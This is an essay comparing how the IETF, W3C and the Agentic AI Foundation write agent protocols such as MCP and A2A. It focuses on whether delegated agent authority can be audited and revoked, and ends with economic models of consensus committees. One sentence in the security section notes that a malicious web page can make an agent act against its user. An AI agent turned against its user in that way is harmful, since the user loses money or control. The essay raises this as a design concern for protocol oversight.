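# Rough-consensus internet standardization and its lessons for AI agent interoperability protocols

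## Agent protocols, standards bodies and two safety properties

An agent protocol is a shared set of message rules that an AI agent uses to reach tools, services or other agents. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) describes AI agents as software applications that use large language models to perform tasks for people or other agents. Anthropic released the most widely used agent protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund inside the Linux Foundation financed by its members, now hosts both. The internet's older protocols mostly came from two older bodies that work in public, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the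 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

If an agent can spend someone's money, it matters whether anyone can establish afterwards what it did and on whose authority, and whether the person who gave that authority can revoke it. Both depend partly on what the protocol requires, and therefore on who writes it and how.

### From specification to standard

A protocol fixes the format of messages and the order in which programs exchange them, so that programs from companies that have never coordinated can still work together. The document that sets this out is called a specification. One advantage of a shared protocol is that developers have less to build. Ten AI applications and a hundred tools need up to 1,000 custom adapters if every pair has its own, but only 110 implementations if all of them follow one protocol. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues,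 2026) describes MCP as a response to the growing number of custom adapters.

A specification can become a standard by formal adoption, when an organization approves the text under its own procedure and publishes it as the agreed way to do something. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a text that the organization has agreed is "the description of how to do it", and says the IETF does not attempt to mandate or police its use.

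A specification can also become a standard simply because people use it. Once enough developers have built on it, anyone who departs from it loses interoperability with the rest. For this reason, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) calls the boundary between protocol and standard blurred. It adds that implementers are free to deviate, but because a protocol becomes more valuable as more people use it, whoever controls the specification has great influence over implementers without any formal authority.

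The two routes competed in the 1980s. The International Organization for Standardization and the international telephone authorities' committee drew up a complete family of networking standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), through national delegations and before there were working implementations. The European Community, IBM and DEC all backed it. Meanwhile, TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic, was spreading through universities. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many of the committees working on OSI were coordinating by email that ran over TCP/IP. Despite its official backing, too few people ran OSI for it to survive as a working suite, though one piece of it, the X.509 digital certificate, is still used in internet security.

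Bucknall and colleagues borrow a classification that distinguishes formal standards organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union, from industry-led consortia that lack government recognition and from standards promoted by a single company. MCP began as a single company's standard and moved to a consortium in December 2025. The IETF and the AAIF both count as consortia, so any difference between them has to come from how they work internally.

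The industry uses the word "standard" loosely. Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), said there is "a big difference between an open protocol and open standard" in an interview for Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). On the same day, the foundation's own announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), called A2A "the open standard for inter-agent communication". A2A may be a standard in Alvestrand's sense, since an organization stands behind the text, but it has not been through the IETF or W3C.

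### A tool call in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides MCP into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant. It coordinates the language model, keeps the conversation, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. The host starts a client for each outside service, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own computer or on another company's machines.

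The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, is a weather service:

1. The client sends a request for the tool list. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the inputs it takes. Here there is one tool, `get_weather`, which needs a location.
2. The model reads the descriptions and decides, from what the user has asked, whether to use a tool and with what inputs.
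3. The client sends a call with the tool's name and the argument "New York".
4. The server does the work and returns a result, 72°F and partly cloudy, with a flag to show that no error occurred.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which answers the user or makes another call.

Booking a flight takes the same steps as checking the weather, but the second step is much more serious because the model makes the choice. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the user the inputs before sending them. It leaves the design of that interface to the developer.

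An MCP server may offer different tools to different callers, depending on the authorization sent with each request. This authorization is usually an access token, a digital credential that lets software act within set limits until it expires or someone revokes it. MCP has no session linking one request to the next, so a purchase that takes several calls needs an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, that the server issues and the model repeats. MCP handles this number as an ordinary string, so a person who later reconstructs the purchase from the messages has to know what it meant.

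### A task handover in A2A

A tool does roughly what its schema describes, whereas another agent plans, asks questions and may take hours. The A2A project therefore recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents (A2A Protocol, *A2A and MCP*). Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact.

The agent card is a public file at a fixed address on a company's web domain. It describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to send requests and how to authenticate. An agent looking for help reads the card, picks the first listed connection type that it supports, and sends a message. In one example in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the message is "Book me a flight". The remote agent opens a task with its own identifier, marks it as needing input, and asks where the traveller wants to fly from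 and to. The calling agent replies under the same identifier that the flight is from San Francisco to New York.

From there the task can end in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The remote agent returns any output, such as an itinerary, as an artifact. If the task takes a long time, the calling agent can check its status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or provide a web address where the remote agent posts them. It can also ask the remote agent to cancel the task, but the specification does not guarantee success, since the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the agent cannot stop it.

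What the calling agent never gets is a view inside. The card, the task's status and the results are visible, and the remote agent's tools, memory, model and plan are not. This suits companies that want to offer an agent without giving away how it works. It has a cost, though. Xiong and colleagues argue that the same opacity makes it harder to verify what happened and to assign liability, and that production use will need richer audit trails than the protocol alone guarantees. (Theirs is an architectural review, so this is a judgement about the design and not a finding from deployed systems.)

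One job often uses both protocols. An agent accepts a task over A2A and then calls its own tools over MCP to complete it. The agent that delegated the task sees the A2A part of the job.

### The IETF, W3C and AAIF

The IETF dates from 1986 and grew out of the group of researchers who had built ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. It maintains most core internet protocols, including TCP, IP, HTTP for web traffic, TLS for encryption and DNS for domain names. It has no members, and anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. People participate as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. By the IETF's own count, more than 7,000 people a year write documents, join discussions or attend one of its three annual meetings. Work begins with an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which has no standing until the IETF adopts it. Rosenberg and Jennings's framework for agent protocols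 is an Internet-Draft. Finished documents are published as numbered RFCs, short for "Request for Comments".

W3C writes the standards behind web pages and browsers. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded it in 1994. Unlike the IETF, it is a membership body. According to W3C's *Who we are*, it has more than 330 member organizations, and their dues provide most of the money for a staff of about 50. Until January 2023, W3C was not a legal entity, and four host institutions handled its legal and financial affairs. It is now a non-profit organization.

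The AAIF is much younger, announced on 9 December 2025 by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source software. It began with three projects: the protocol MCP, the agent goose, and AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents instructions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, listed eight founding "platinum" members at $350,000: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google had given A2A to the wider Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it moved to the AAIF in August 2026. By that month the AAIF had grown from fewer than 40 members to 247, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). MCP and A2A both had working code and users before they joined the AAIF.

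### Auditability and revocability

Rosenberg and Jennings use travel as one of their cases, and it illustrates both safety properties well. A traveller has accounts with two airlines and grants a software travel agent an access token for each. The agent compares flights and books one. In a variant, the travel agent passes the booking to an agent run by the airline, which might then call a payment tool. This is a delegation chain, in which a user authorizes an agent and that agent in turn authorizes another agent or tool. Google Cloud and PayPal are already extending A2A to support payments in such chains, with a separate protocol for authorizing payments between shopping and merchant agents.

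Auditability means that someone entitled to check can later establish which agent acted, what it did, and on whose authority. For example, if the traveller asked for an economy seat under $400 and was charged $1,900, an auditor could trace the charge to the agent that made it and establish who had authorised that agent to act.

**Is there a record?** The travel company has a record of the conversation, the airline's agent has one of the task, and the card company has one of the charge. Each record may be complete but not linked to the others. Rosenberg and Jennings also allow for the travel company reaching the airline through its own service account instead of a token from the traveller. The airline's log may then name only the travel company, with no link to the person who gave the instruction.

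The travel company and the airline each keep their own log, and each has a reason to blame the other. A record is more trustworthy if a party with nothing to gain from changing it holds a copy, or if a digital signature would expose a change. A2A's first stable version, from March 2026, added signed agent cards, which help a caller check whose agent it has reached but are not evidence of what the agent did next.

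**Who may read the log?** Even a perfect log on the airline's servers doesn't help a traveller who cannot access it. The card issuer, an employer who paid for the trip and a court may each have a claim to see part of it.

The traveller now wants to stop the agent before it books the hotel as well. Revocability means that authority given to an agent can be withdrawn, and that the withdrawal takes effect everywhere within a known time.

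The traveller should presumably be able to withdraw the authority, but the employer may need the same power on a business trip, and so may an airline that suspects fraud.

Some revoked access tokens keep working until they expire unless the service that accepts them checks with the issuer. If an airline doesn't check and the token lasts an hour, the agent can keep shopping for up to an hour after the traveller revokes its access.

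Withdrawing the travel agent's token may leave the airline's agent with a credential of its own. For example, the three parties in a chain might take up to five minutes, one hour and 24 hours respectively to act on a withdrawal. If all three check the same source, all authority ends within 24 hours. If each is notified only by the party before it, the delays can add up to 25 hours and five minutes. If any party has no time limit, the chain as a whole has none.

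Revoking an agent's authority does not undo what it has already done, so the $1,900 ticket stays bought unless the airline refunds it. Canceling a task is not revocation, since the agent may keep its credentials and start another. The two properties also depend on each other, because nobody can withdraw an agent's authority without knowing the agent has it, and knowing that requires a record.

Having the traveller confirm every payment would give only limited protection against this. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post that gives personal opinions and not the IETF's position, calls for people to confirm when a restaurant booking costs money, but raises the concern of prompt fatigue, the tendency of users who see too many requests to stop reading them. Confirmation also covers only what the application is designed to ask about.

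Both properties can conflict with confidentiality. The records that would settle the dispute over the ticket might also hold the traveller's passport number, home address and employer's name. MCP deliberately keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. This limits what a hotel-search tool can learn about the traveller, but it also leaves each server with only a fragment of the history, and only the host has a full record. A smaller version of the same trade-off occurs within the messages. A server can have chosen inputs copied into a request's outer headers, where network equipment can act on them without opening the rest. The specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data, because whoever runs that equipment can read the headers.

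Fast revocation can also leak information. If the airline asks the token's issuer before each use whether the token is still valid, the issuer learns when and where the traveller is shopping.

### The central question

Which features of a standards process tend to produce a protocol that lets people audit its use and withdraw authority granted through it? A process feature here means a rule or habit of a standards body that could affect the protocols it produces, such as a mandatory security review or a procedure that lets participants remove leaders.

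Bucknall and colleagues fear that MCP could accumulate security flaws that are hard to fix later, as the early internet did, and do so faster. The internet's designers worked for a small community of people who trusted one another, and TCP/IP had no way to verify a message's stated source, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine. Adding security later was slow and expensive, partly because each user gained little from upgrading until the others did. One count found over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts.

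The open, informal community from which the IETF grew left security out of the early protocols, which suggests that openness is not enough. If the older bodies have something to teach the newer one, it is more likely to be particular rules and habits, some of them learned late, than openness itself.

No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Written rules show what a participant can force a body to do, but not how often anyone succeeds. Economic models can isolate one mechanism, such as the effect of commercial interests on the speed of agreement, and statistics can test whether real committees behave that way. Case histories show whether a particular objection changed a protocol, but the disputes people write about are seldom typical. The MCP and A2A specifications set out what a developer must build to conform, but only measurements of working systems show whether anyone did, which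 matters a good deal if standards are as voluntary as Alvestrand's definition makes them. The agent proposals now before the IETF and W3C show whether these older bodies are addressing the two properties at all.

It is hard to show that a standards body's process caused its protocols to have particular features. TCP/IP grew over decades on public money, while companies built MCP in months, so the two differ in much more than process. Even if one body's protocols were found to be easier to audit, its rules might not be the reason. The case that a rule produced a particular feature is stronger when researchers can trace how the rule led to an actual objection or review, how that led to specific text in the specification, and how systems then followed that text.

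## The written rules of the IETF, W3C and the foundation behind MCP and A2A

The handling of an outsider's objection to a draft depends on which body is writing it. Suppose an engineer who works for none of the companies behind a draft payment protocol for agents finds that a traveller cannot withdraw an agent's authority to pay before the token expires. At the IETF, the working group is supposed to answer her objection before the text can pass. At W3C, she can demand a ruling from a council. In the MCP project, the draft's author has to record her objection, and eight people then decide.

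### From Internet-Draft to RFC

The IETF publishes its process rules in the same numbered series as its protocols. The basic text is RFC 2026, Scott Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996), which later RFCs amend. The usual route to an RFC has six steps:

1. Someone submits an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless the author posts a new version. If no working group covers the subject, supporters can ask for a birds of a feather session (BoF), a meeting that tests whether it deserves one.
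2. A working group adopts the draft. From then on the group controls the text, and the author edits on its behalf.
3. When the chairs think the text is ready, they announce a last call within the group and judge whether it has rough consensus.
4. An area director, who supervises a set of working groups, reviews the text and asks for a last call across the whole IETF, lasting at least two weeks. Specialist reviewers, including a security team, usually read it around this time.
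5. The area directors, who together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), ballot on it. Any one of them can enter a "discuss", which normally holds the document until the director is satisfied.
6. The RFC Editor prepares the text, the authors check it, and it comes out with a number.

The engineer can object on a public mailing list at any point before the ballot.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), which explains rough consensus, took a shorter route to publication as RFC 7282. Resnick had circulated a version by March 2013, and Jari Arkko, an area director, took it forward without a working group. The IESG issued its *Last Call* (2013) on 7 October and approved the text in its *Document Action* (2014) on 28 April, almost seven months later. The final author review, AUTH48, is named for 48 hours but took eight days.

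Not every RFC is a standard, and Resnick's is an informational one that changes no rule. A protocol on the standards track first becomes a Proposed Standard, and most never advance further. Only the next level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together. The written rules do not generally require any code for a Proposed Standard, although Bucknall and colleagues describe the IETF's process as requiring working implementations alongside a proposal. The IETF did usually work that way during its contest with OSI.

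### Rough consensus and running code

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, gave the IETF its motto at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1992. He said the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". A few weeks earlier, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), then the internet's senior technical committee, had proposed basing the next version of IP on an OSI protocol. Participants objected both to the protocol and to the IAB making the choice. The proposal failed, and the IETF moved the approval of standards from the IAB to the IESG and set up a nominating committee to choose the members of both.

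Bucknall and colleagues trace part of OSI's failure to its committees' need to reconcile competing interests, which made the specifications so complex that compatible software was hard to write. This is better evidence for running code than for rough consensus, because the OSI committees also sought agreement but lacked an early test of whether the agreed text worked. TCP/IP also had a head start in universities and might have won under other rules.

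In Resnick's account, a group has consensus when nobody has a specific objection left. It has *rough* consensus when someone still objects but the group has considered the objection and has a reason to go ahead. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person stop the work by repeating "no".

The chair therefore looks at open issues rather than counting heads. Resnick imagines a working group with more than 100 active participants, a few of whom point out that the protocol will congest the network and has no way of backing off when it does. Nobody replies. The chair announces a last call, and 100 people write in to say the document is ready. There is still no rough consensus, because nobody has dealt with the congestion problem.

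Resnick calls the reverse case the most controversial. Half a dozen experts are doing all the work in a small group, and one of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that expert's own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works acceptably there too and carries less risk. The expert who proposed the change then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none of them replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus against the hundred. This is a useful defence for protocols that large companies care about, because a company is not supposed to gain influence by sending more employees.

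Agreement doesn't count as consensus when an objector gives up out of exhaustion, or when two objectors agree to drop their complaints as a trade, because the problems they raised are still unsolved. Resnick wants the group to answer a technical objection even when the person who raised it has stopped caring or has disappeared.

Humming, the IETF's best-known custom, follows from the same idea. A chair may ask a room to hum for or against an option, which shows roughly where people lean but gives no tally. Its purpose is to find a place to start the discussion. (A real vote would be difficult anyway, since a body without members has no list of voters.)

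These rules give the engineer a right to hear the group's reasons, but not to have the problem fixed. The group may agree that the traveller cannot withdraw the authority, decide that checking every token with its issuer would make payments too slow, and go ahead anyway. Much also depends on the chair, who must judge whether the group has considered an objection or merely outvoted it.

Resnick wrote partly because many chairs were failing to do this, and complained that more and more IETF decisions were indistinguishable from votes. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) disputed that the draft described existing rules. It called the draft a set of enhancements to IETF practice and pointed to the older working group guidelines, under which the "dominant view" of the group prevails. Resnick conceded the difference in the published version. The IETF has thus endorsed the duty to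 answer every objection as a principle, in a document that also admits that many IETF practices are inconsistent with that principle.

### Security text, appeals and recall

Every RFC must contain a section on security considerations. RFC 3552, by Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver (2003), requires authors to state which attacks are out of scope and why, which ones the protocol prevents, and which ones it does not prevent. They must consider at least eavesdropping, the replay of old messages, and the insertion, deletion or alteration of messages in transit.

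This requires authors to disclose a weakness but not to fix it, and it sets no requirement for revoking delegated authority. Its closest concept to auditability is non-repudiation, which means evidence that would convince a third party that someone sent a message. Its standard threat model also assumes that an attacker controls the network but that the computers at either end are uncompromised. This fits agents poorly because a malicious web page can make the agent itself act against its user. The section matters mainly because security reviewers read it. A reviewer who notices that revocation is missing can persuade an area director to enter a "discuss", which the authors must then address.

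If an engineer thinks the chair has misjudged her objection, she can appeal to the area director, then to the IESG and finally to the IAB. She can always appeal on the grounds of a technical error.

A nominating committee selects the people who hear those appeals, mostly for two-year terms. Its ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers who have recently been involved in the IETF, for example by attending three of its last five meetings, and no employer may have more than two seats. The organizers publish the list of volunteers and a formula in advance, then apply the formula to numbers that nobody controls, such as lottery results, so that anyone can repeat the draw. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader. A recall committee, selected in the same way, then needs a three-quarters majority to remove that person.

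In theory, an area director who blocked a revocation clause to suit an employer could therefore be removed from the post. Bucknall and colleagues note that critics still accuse companies of capturing the IETF through employees who participate in it.

### Membership and formal objections at W3C

W3C's working groups consist mainly of people from its member organizations, along with invited experts, who can join without working for a member. Anyone can comment publicly on a draft. The W3C Process Document contains the rules and describes how a specification advances from working draft to candidate recommendation to recommendation.

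A specification needs wide review to become a candidate recommendation. The working group has to show that people outside it had notice and time to comment, and how it dealt with their comments. W3C has standing groups that review drafts from across the organization for accessibility, internationalization, privacy, security and fit with the rest of the web. Authors prepare by completing a security and privacy questionnaire, which includes questions such as what information a feature exposes and whether it needs to. A privacy reviewer might well object to a log that an auditor would want.

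The next step requires adequate implementation experience. The Process Document does not set a required number of implementations, but groups commonly aim for two independent ones of each feature. Representatives of member organizations also review the text before it becomes a recommendation.

Anyone can register a formal objection to a W3C decision, even without a link to a member organization. The objection must identify the decision and give reasons, and ideally it proposes a change that would resolve it. W3C staff first look for a solution that the objector and the group can both accept. If they fail, the question goes to the W3C Council, which consists of the chief executive and two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. Member organizations elect most of the people on those committees. The Council upholds or overturns the objection and publishes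 its reasons. If enough member organizations object to the ruling, they can force a vote on it.

For most of W3C's history, until 2023, its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, had the final say, including in the 2017 dispute over copy-protected video in browsers. W3C then replaced the role with a council.

### The AAIF's board and MCP's maintainers

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) ties influence to membership fees. Each of its eight platinum members appoints one person to the Governing Board, which controls the budget and considers new projects, and one to the Technical Committee, which looks after technical vision and good practice. The charter caps the tier at eight, and the foundation's membership page marks it "not available". For companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, gold membership costs $200,000 and silver costs from $5,000 to $75,000, depending on company size. Gold members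 together elect one of the board's nine members, while silver members have no seat on either body. According to the Linux Foundation, Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined as gold members in August 2026.

Bucknall and colleagues compared this with two other funds at the Linux Foundation: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running applications across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a toolkit for building AI models. Both also give each platinum member a board seat, but they distribute the other seats more widely. CNCF has one gold seat for every five gold members, up to three, and PyTorch has one for every three. Both have one silver seat for every ten silver members, up to three. CNCF's projects also elect two developers to its board, and the CNCF charter rejects "pay-to-play" decision-making.

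CNCF has a separate advisory board for end users, which are organizations that run the software but do not sell it. The AAIF has none. A bank or an airline that lets agents spend money probably wants audit records and quick revocation more than a company selling agents does, so this omission may matter more for the two safety properties than the exact number of gold seats.

The AAIF's charter also sets a three-year "startup period", during which any platinum member that contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, new projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. No company can pass a measure through the board alone, but Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. Bucknall and colleagues did not find the cap in either of the other two funds, and the startup period appears to be unique to the AAIF. When A2A joined, the AAIF argued that its 150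 or more partner organizations, many of them competitors, would stay together only "under governance that no single participant controls".

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six core maintainers steer the MCP specification, which the AAIF's board does not write. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. MCP's governance page calls the lead maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking term from the open-source world.

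Leads are appointed "for life," but Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two inventors, is already an emeritus lead. In an April 2026 post for Model Context Protocol (2026), Soria Parra announced Delimarsky's promotion and the appointment of Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a core maintainer. The succession rules let the remaining lead choose the replacement, so ordinary contributors have no vote.

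Bucknall and colleagues find no way for the community to remove an unpopular lead. However, the Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder, which defines the project's roles, lets the core maintainers determine that a lead is unable to continue. It also lets the project revoke a role for misconduct or prolonged absence "following appropriate review", but doesn't specify who would review a lead. Neither provision covers a bad technical decision.

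Only the two lead maintainers may propose amendments to the rules, but an amendment also needs the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude from the leads' exclusive right to propose amendments that they alone can decide to make the project more accountable. The leads don't have the final vote, although they can replace the people who do.

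As at the IETF, people serve as individuals, and MCP reserves no seats for companies. One reason, according to Model Context Protocol, is to prevent capture by a single organization. But Bucknall and colleagues found that the whole leadership worked for the eight platinum members, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is both a core maintainer and a member of the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board.

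### How a change to MCP passes

The unit of change in MCP is the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that sets out a feature and the reasons for it. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs in July 2025 as a way for anyone to propose a change, starting with a post on the code-hosting site GitHub. The path has become more demanding since. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal now goes through these steps:

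1. The author takes the idea to the MCP working group for that area, wins its agreement and builds a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
2. The working group sponsors the proposal, and one person acts as sponsor on its behalf. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant.
3. The sponsor puts it on the agenda of the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They accept it, reject it or send it back with comments. They look at the prototype, the benefit to MCP's users, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles.
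4. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. Someone also has to write a conformance test that covers every "must" and "should" in the proposal, or document why a given statement has no check.
5. The sponsor confirms that everything is there and marks the proposal final.

MCP's rules are stricter than the IETF's in one respect. The IETF can approve a Proposed Standard without any code, whereas a change to MCP's observable behaviour needs a prototype, a reference implementation and a test. If MCP adopted a rule that servers must stop accepting a withdrawn token within five minutes, the project would have to produce a test for it or explain in writing why it had none. The test can only cover what the specification requires, and a change can become final before software makers adopt it.

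Every proposal must also state its security implications, or say that it has none. The author has to record the objections, the alternatives and the evidence of consensus. But the guidelines do not stop the core maintainers from accepting a proposal while an objection is unanswered. The author would have to record our engineer's complaint, but the core maintainers might or might not take it seriously.

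If instead she wanted to propose her own revocation rule, she would first need the working group's support, and she would wait longer if the subject were outside the roadmap's priorities. Only "members" can open a change to the specification, and becoming one takes two to three months of activity and the backing of existing members, though a working group's leader can open the change for her. If the core maintainers reject it, she may revise it or write a competing proposal, but she cannot appeal the merits to anyone outside the project. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side, but this rule does not cover the core maintainers' own decisions.

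### A2A's steering committee

A2A has its own steering committee, and it kept separate technical leadership when it moved to the AAIF. Its governance file from before the move gives eight companies one seat each: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appoints an employee and can replace that person at will. MCP's rules, by contrast, treat company employees as individuals.

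The committee aims for a consensus and votes when it cannot reach one. A meeting needs half the members for a quorum, and a decision needs a majority of those present, so three of the eight members can decide when only four attend, while an electronic vote needs five. A2A uses the same quorum and majority rules to decide whether an experimental extension becomes official.

Company seats were meant to be temporary. The file required the committee to choose a lasting arrangement, such as elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began or at another time it chose. The default date is December 2026, counting from Google's donation of A2A in June 2025. The committee could vote to keep the company seats, but it has a date by which to consider the question.

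### The rules side by side

Practice can be looser or stricter than these written rules. An IETF chair might let a majority win, as Resnick complained, and MCP's core maintainers might answer every objection although nothing requires them to.

| Process feature | IETF | W3C | MCP, within the AAIF | A2A, before joining the AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone, as an individual | Member organizations and invited experts; anyone can comment | Anyone, but only project "members" can open changes to the specification | Anyone can contribute |
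| Who decides | Chairs judge rough consensus; the IESG approves | Working group, then review by member organizations | Core maintainers; leads have a veto | Eight company representatives, by majority if necessary |
| Effect of an objection | Group should answer it before the text passes | Formal objection needs a resolution or a ruling | Author records it | Committee can outvote it |
| Security | Required section and specialist review | Review for security and privacy | Required section | No rule in the governance file |
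| Working code | Only for the higher level of standard | Required for a recommendation | Prototype, reference implementation and usually a test | Required for official extensions |
| Appeal | Area director, IESG, IAB | Council, then possibly a member vote | None beyond the project's maintainers | None in the governance file |
| Choice of leaders | Committee drawn by lot | Members elect most of the Council | Leads appoint core maintainers and their own successors | Companies appoint |
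| Removal of leaders | Petition and recall committee | Mainly by election | Leads remove core maintainers; no recall of leads | The appointing company |

The third row matters most to the engineer. MCP compares well on code and fairly well on written security analysis, but an outsider has no way to delay a text until someone addresses her point.

### The case for concentrated control

There are decent reasons to run a young protocol this way. MCP is changing quickly, and a small group can keep its parts consistent with one another. OSI's overloaded specifications show the risk of the alternative. The Model Context Protocol proposal that set up the contributor ladder describes the core maintainer role as deliberately limited to keep the technical vision coherent, with working groups taking on some of the load. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a concentrated leadership might be good for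 security, because it could impose a protective feature without waiting for everyone to agree. It could also refuse one that did not suit its members' employers, though Bucknall and colleagues do not allege that anyone has abused this power.

Xiong and colleagues see the AAIF more favourably, as a neutral home that the protocols reached unusually early. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Microsoft, a platinum member of the foundation. Their point about timing is still fair, because the IETF set up its nominating committee only after its leaders had provoked a revolt.

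Bucknall and colleagues say that nothing in the rules of MCP or the foundation has an expiry date except the AAIF's startup period, in reply to the argument that the concentration of power is temporary. Speed and coherence do not explain the lack of a removal rule either, since PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the final word, and a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes, CNCF's best-known project, has a seven-member steering committee that active contributors elect for two-year terms. Python, which MCP cites as a model for its hierarchy, replaced its benevolent dictator with an elected council after he stepped down in 2018. A removal rule would have little effect on MCP in ordinary times, since nobody would need to use it while the leads were doing well.

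As a last resort, people who disagree with the leads can fork the project, meaning copy it and develop it separately. MCP's specification is under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may legally take the text and add the revocation rule that the leads refused. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this is a practical threat, because the companies that could sustain a rival already back MCP through the AAIF. A fork is also no use to people who depend on the protocol without writing it, such as the traveller whose agent has overspent, because the airline would still be running the original.

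## Economic models and statistical studies of consensus committees

A fork of MCP with a better revocation rule would start with no users. This is a serious handicap because protocols tend to become more valuable as more people use them (network effects).

Suppose 1,000 companies exchange agent messages over one protocol, and each gains $10 a year from every company it can reach. A rival protocol with proper revocation would be worth $15 a year per connection, so every company would be better off if they all moved. But when only 100 have moved, the next one gains about $1,500 a year and gives up about $9,000. A company loses money by moving until about 400 others have moved.

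Companies can avoid choosing between two protocols by supporting both or by using converters between them. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists this as one of four ways to make products work together. The others are letting each user choose separately, negotiating in a standards body, and following a leader. MCP spread mainly by the last of these, after Anthropic released it and OpenAI adopted it across its products in March 2025.

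When MCP changed its preferred way of registering clients in November 2025, it kept the earlier method as a fallback, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that continuing to support insecure older versions can give attackers a way in. A committee that takes years to agree may therefore miss the time when audit and revocation are easiest to add.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which delay hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. Two companies each propose a design. Each knows the quality of its own design but not of the other's. They cannot pay each other off or merge the designs, and neither earns anything until they agree, so the talks last until one concedes.

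If the committee adopts a design of quality *q*, the winner receives *Wq* and the loser *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. The winner's extra share might come from patents, existing customers or a head start in development. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, so *v* = 1 means the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

A company with a weak design has little reason to hold out, because a larger share of a poor standard's value may be worth no more to it than a smaller share of a standard that is probably better. A company with a strong design has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer. In equilibrium, this difference in waiting time means that the better design always wins.

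If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model implies that a company backing a design of quality *q* concedes when the fraction of the original value left is (1 − *q*²)^*v*. With *v* = 1 and two designs of quality 0.6 and 0.8, the company backing the weaker one concedes when 64% of the value is left, which takes about four and a half years if the companies discount the future at 10% a year. The outcome is worth 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given 0.7 on average, even though it picks the worse design half the time.

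If the weaker design had a quality of only 0.2, its owner would have conceded after about five months, with 96% of the value left. The outcome would be worth 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Consensus weeds out bad designs well but is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral participant who cannot judge the designs but can break a deadlock. This person waits long enough for weak designs to drop out and then picks one of the survivors at random. Averaging over all possible pairs of designs gives the following values, where choosing the better design immediately would be worth 0.67:

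| Winner's payoff relative to the loser's | Wait until one side concedes | Coin toss on day one | Neutral tie-breaker after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 times | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

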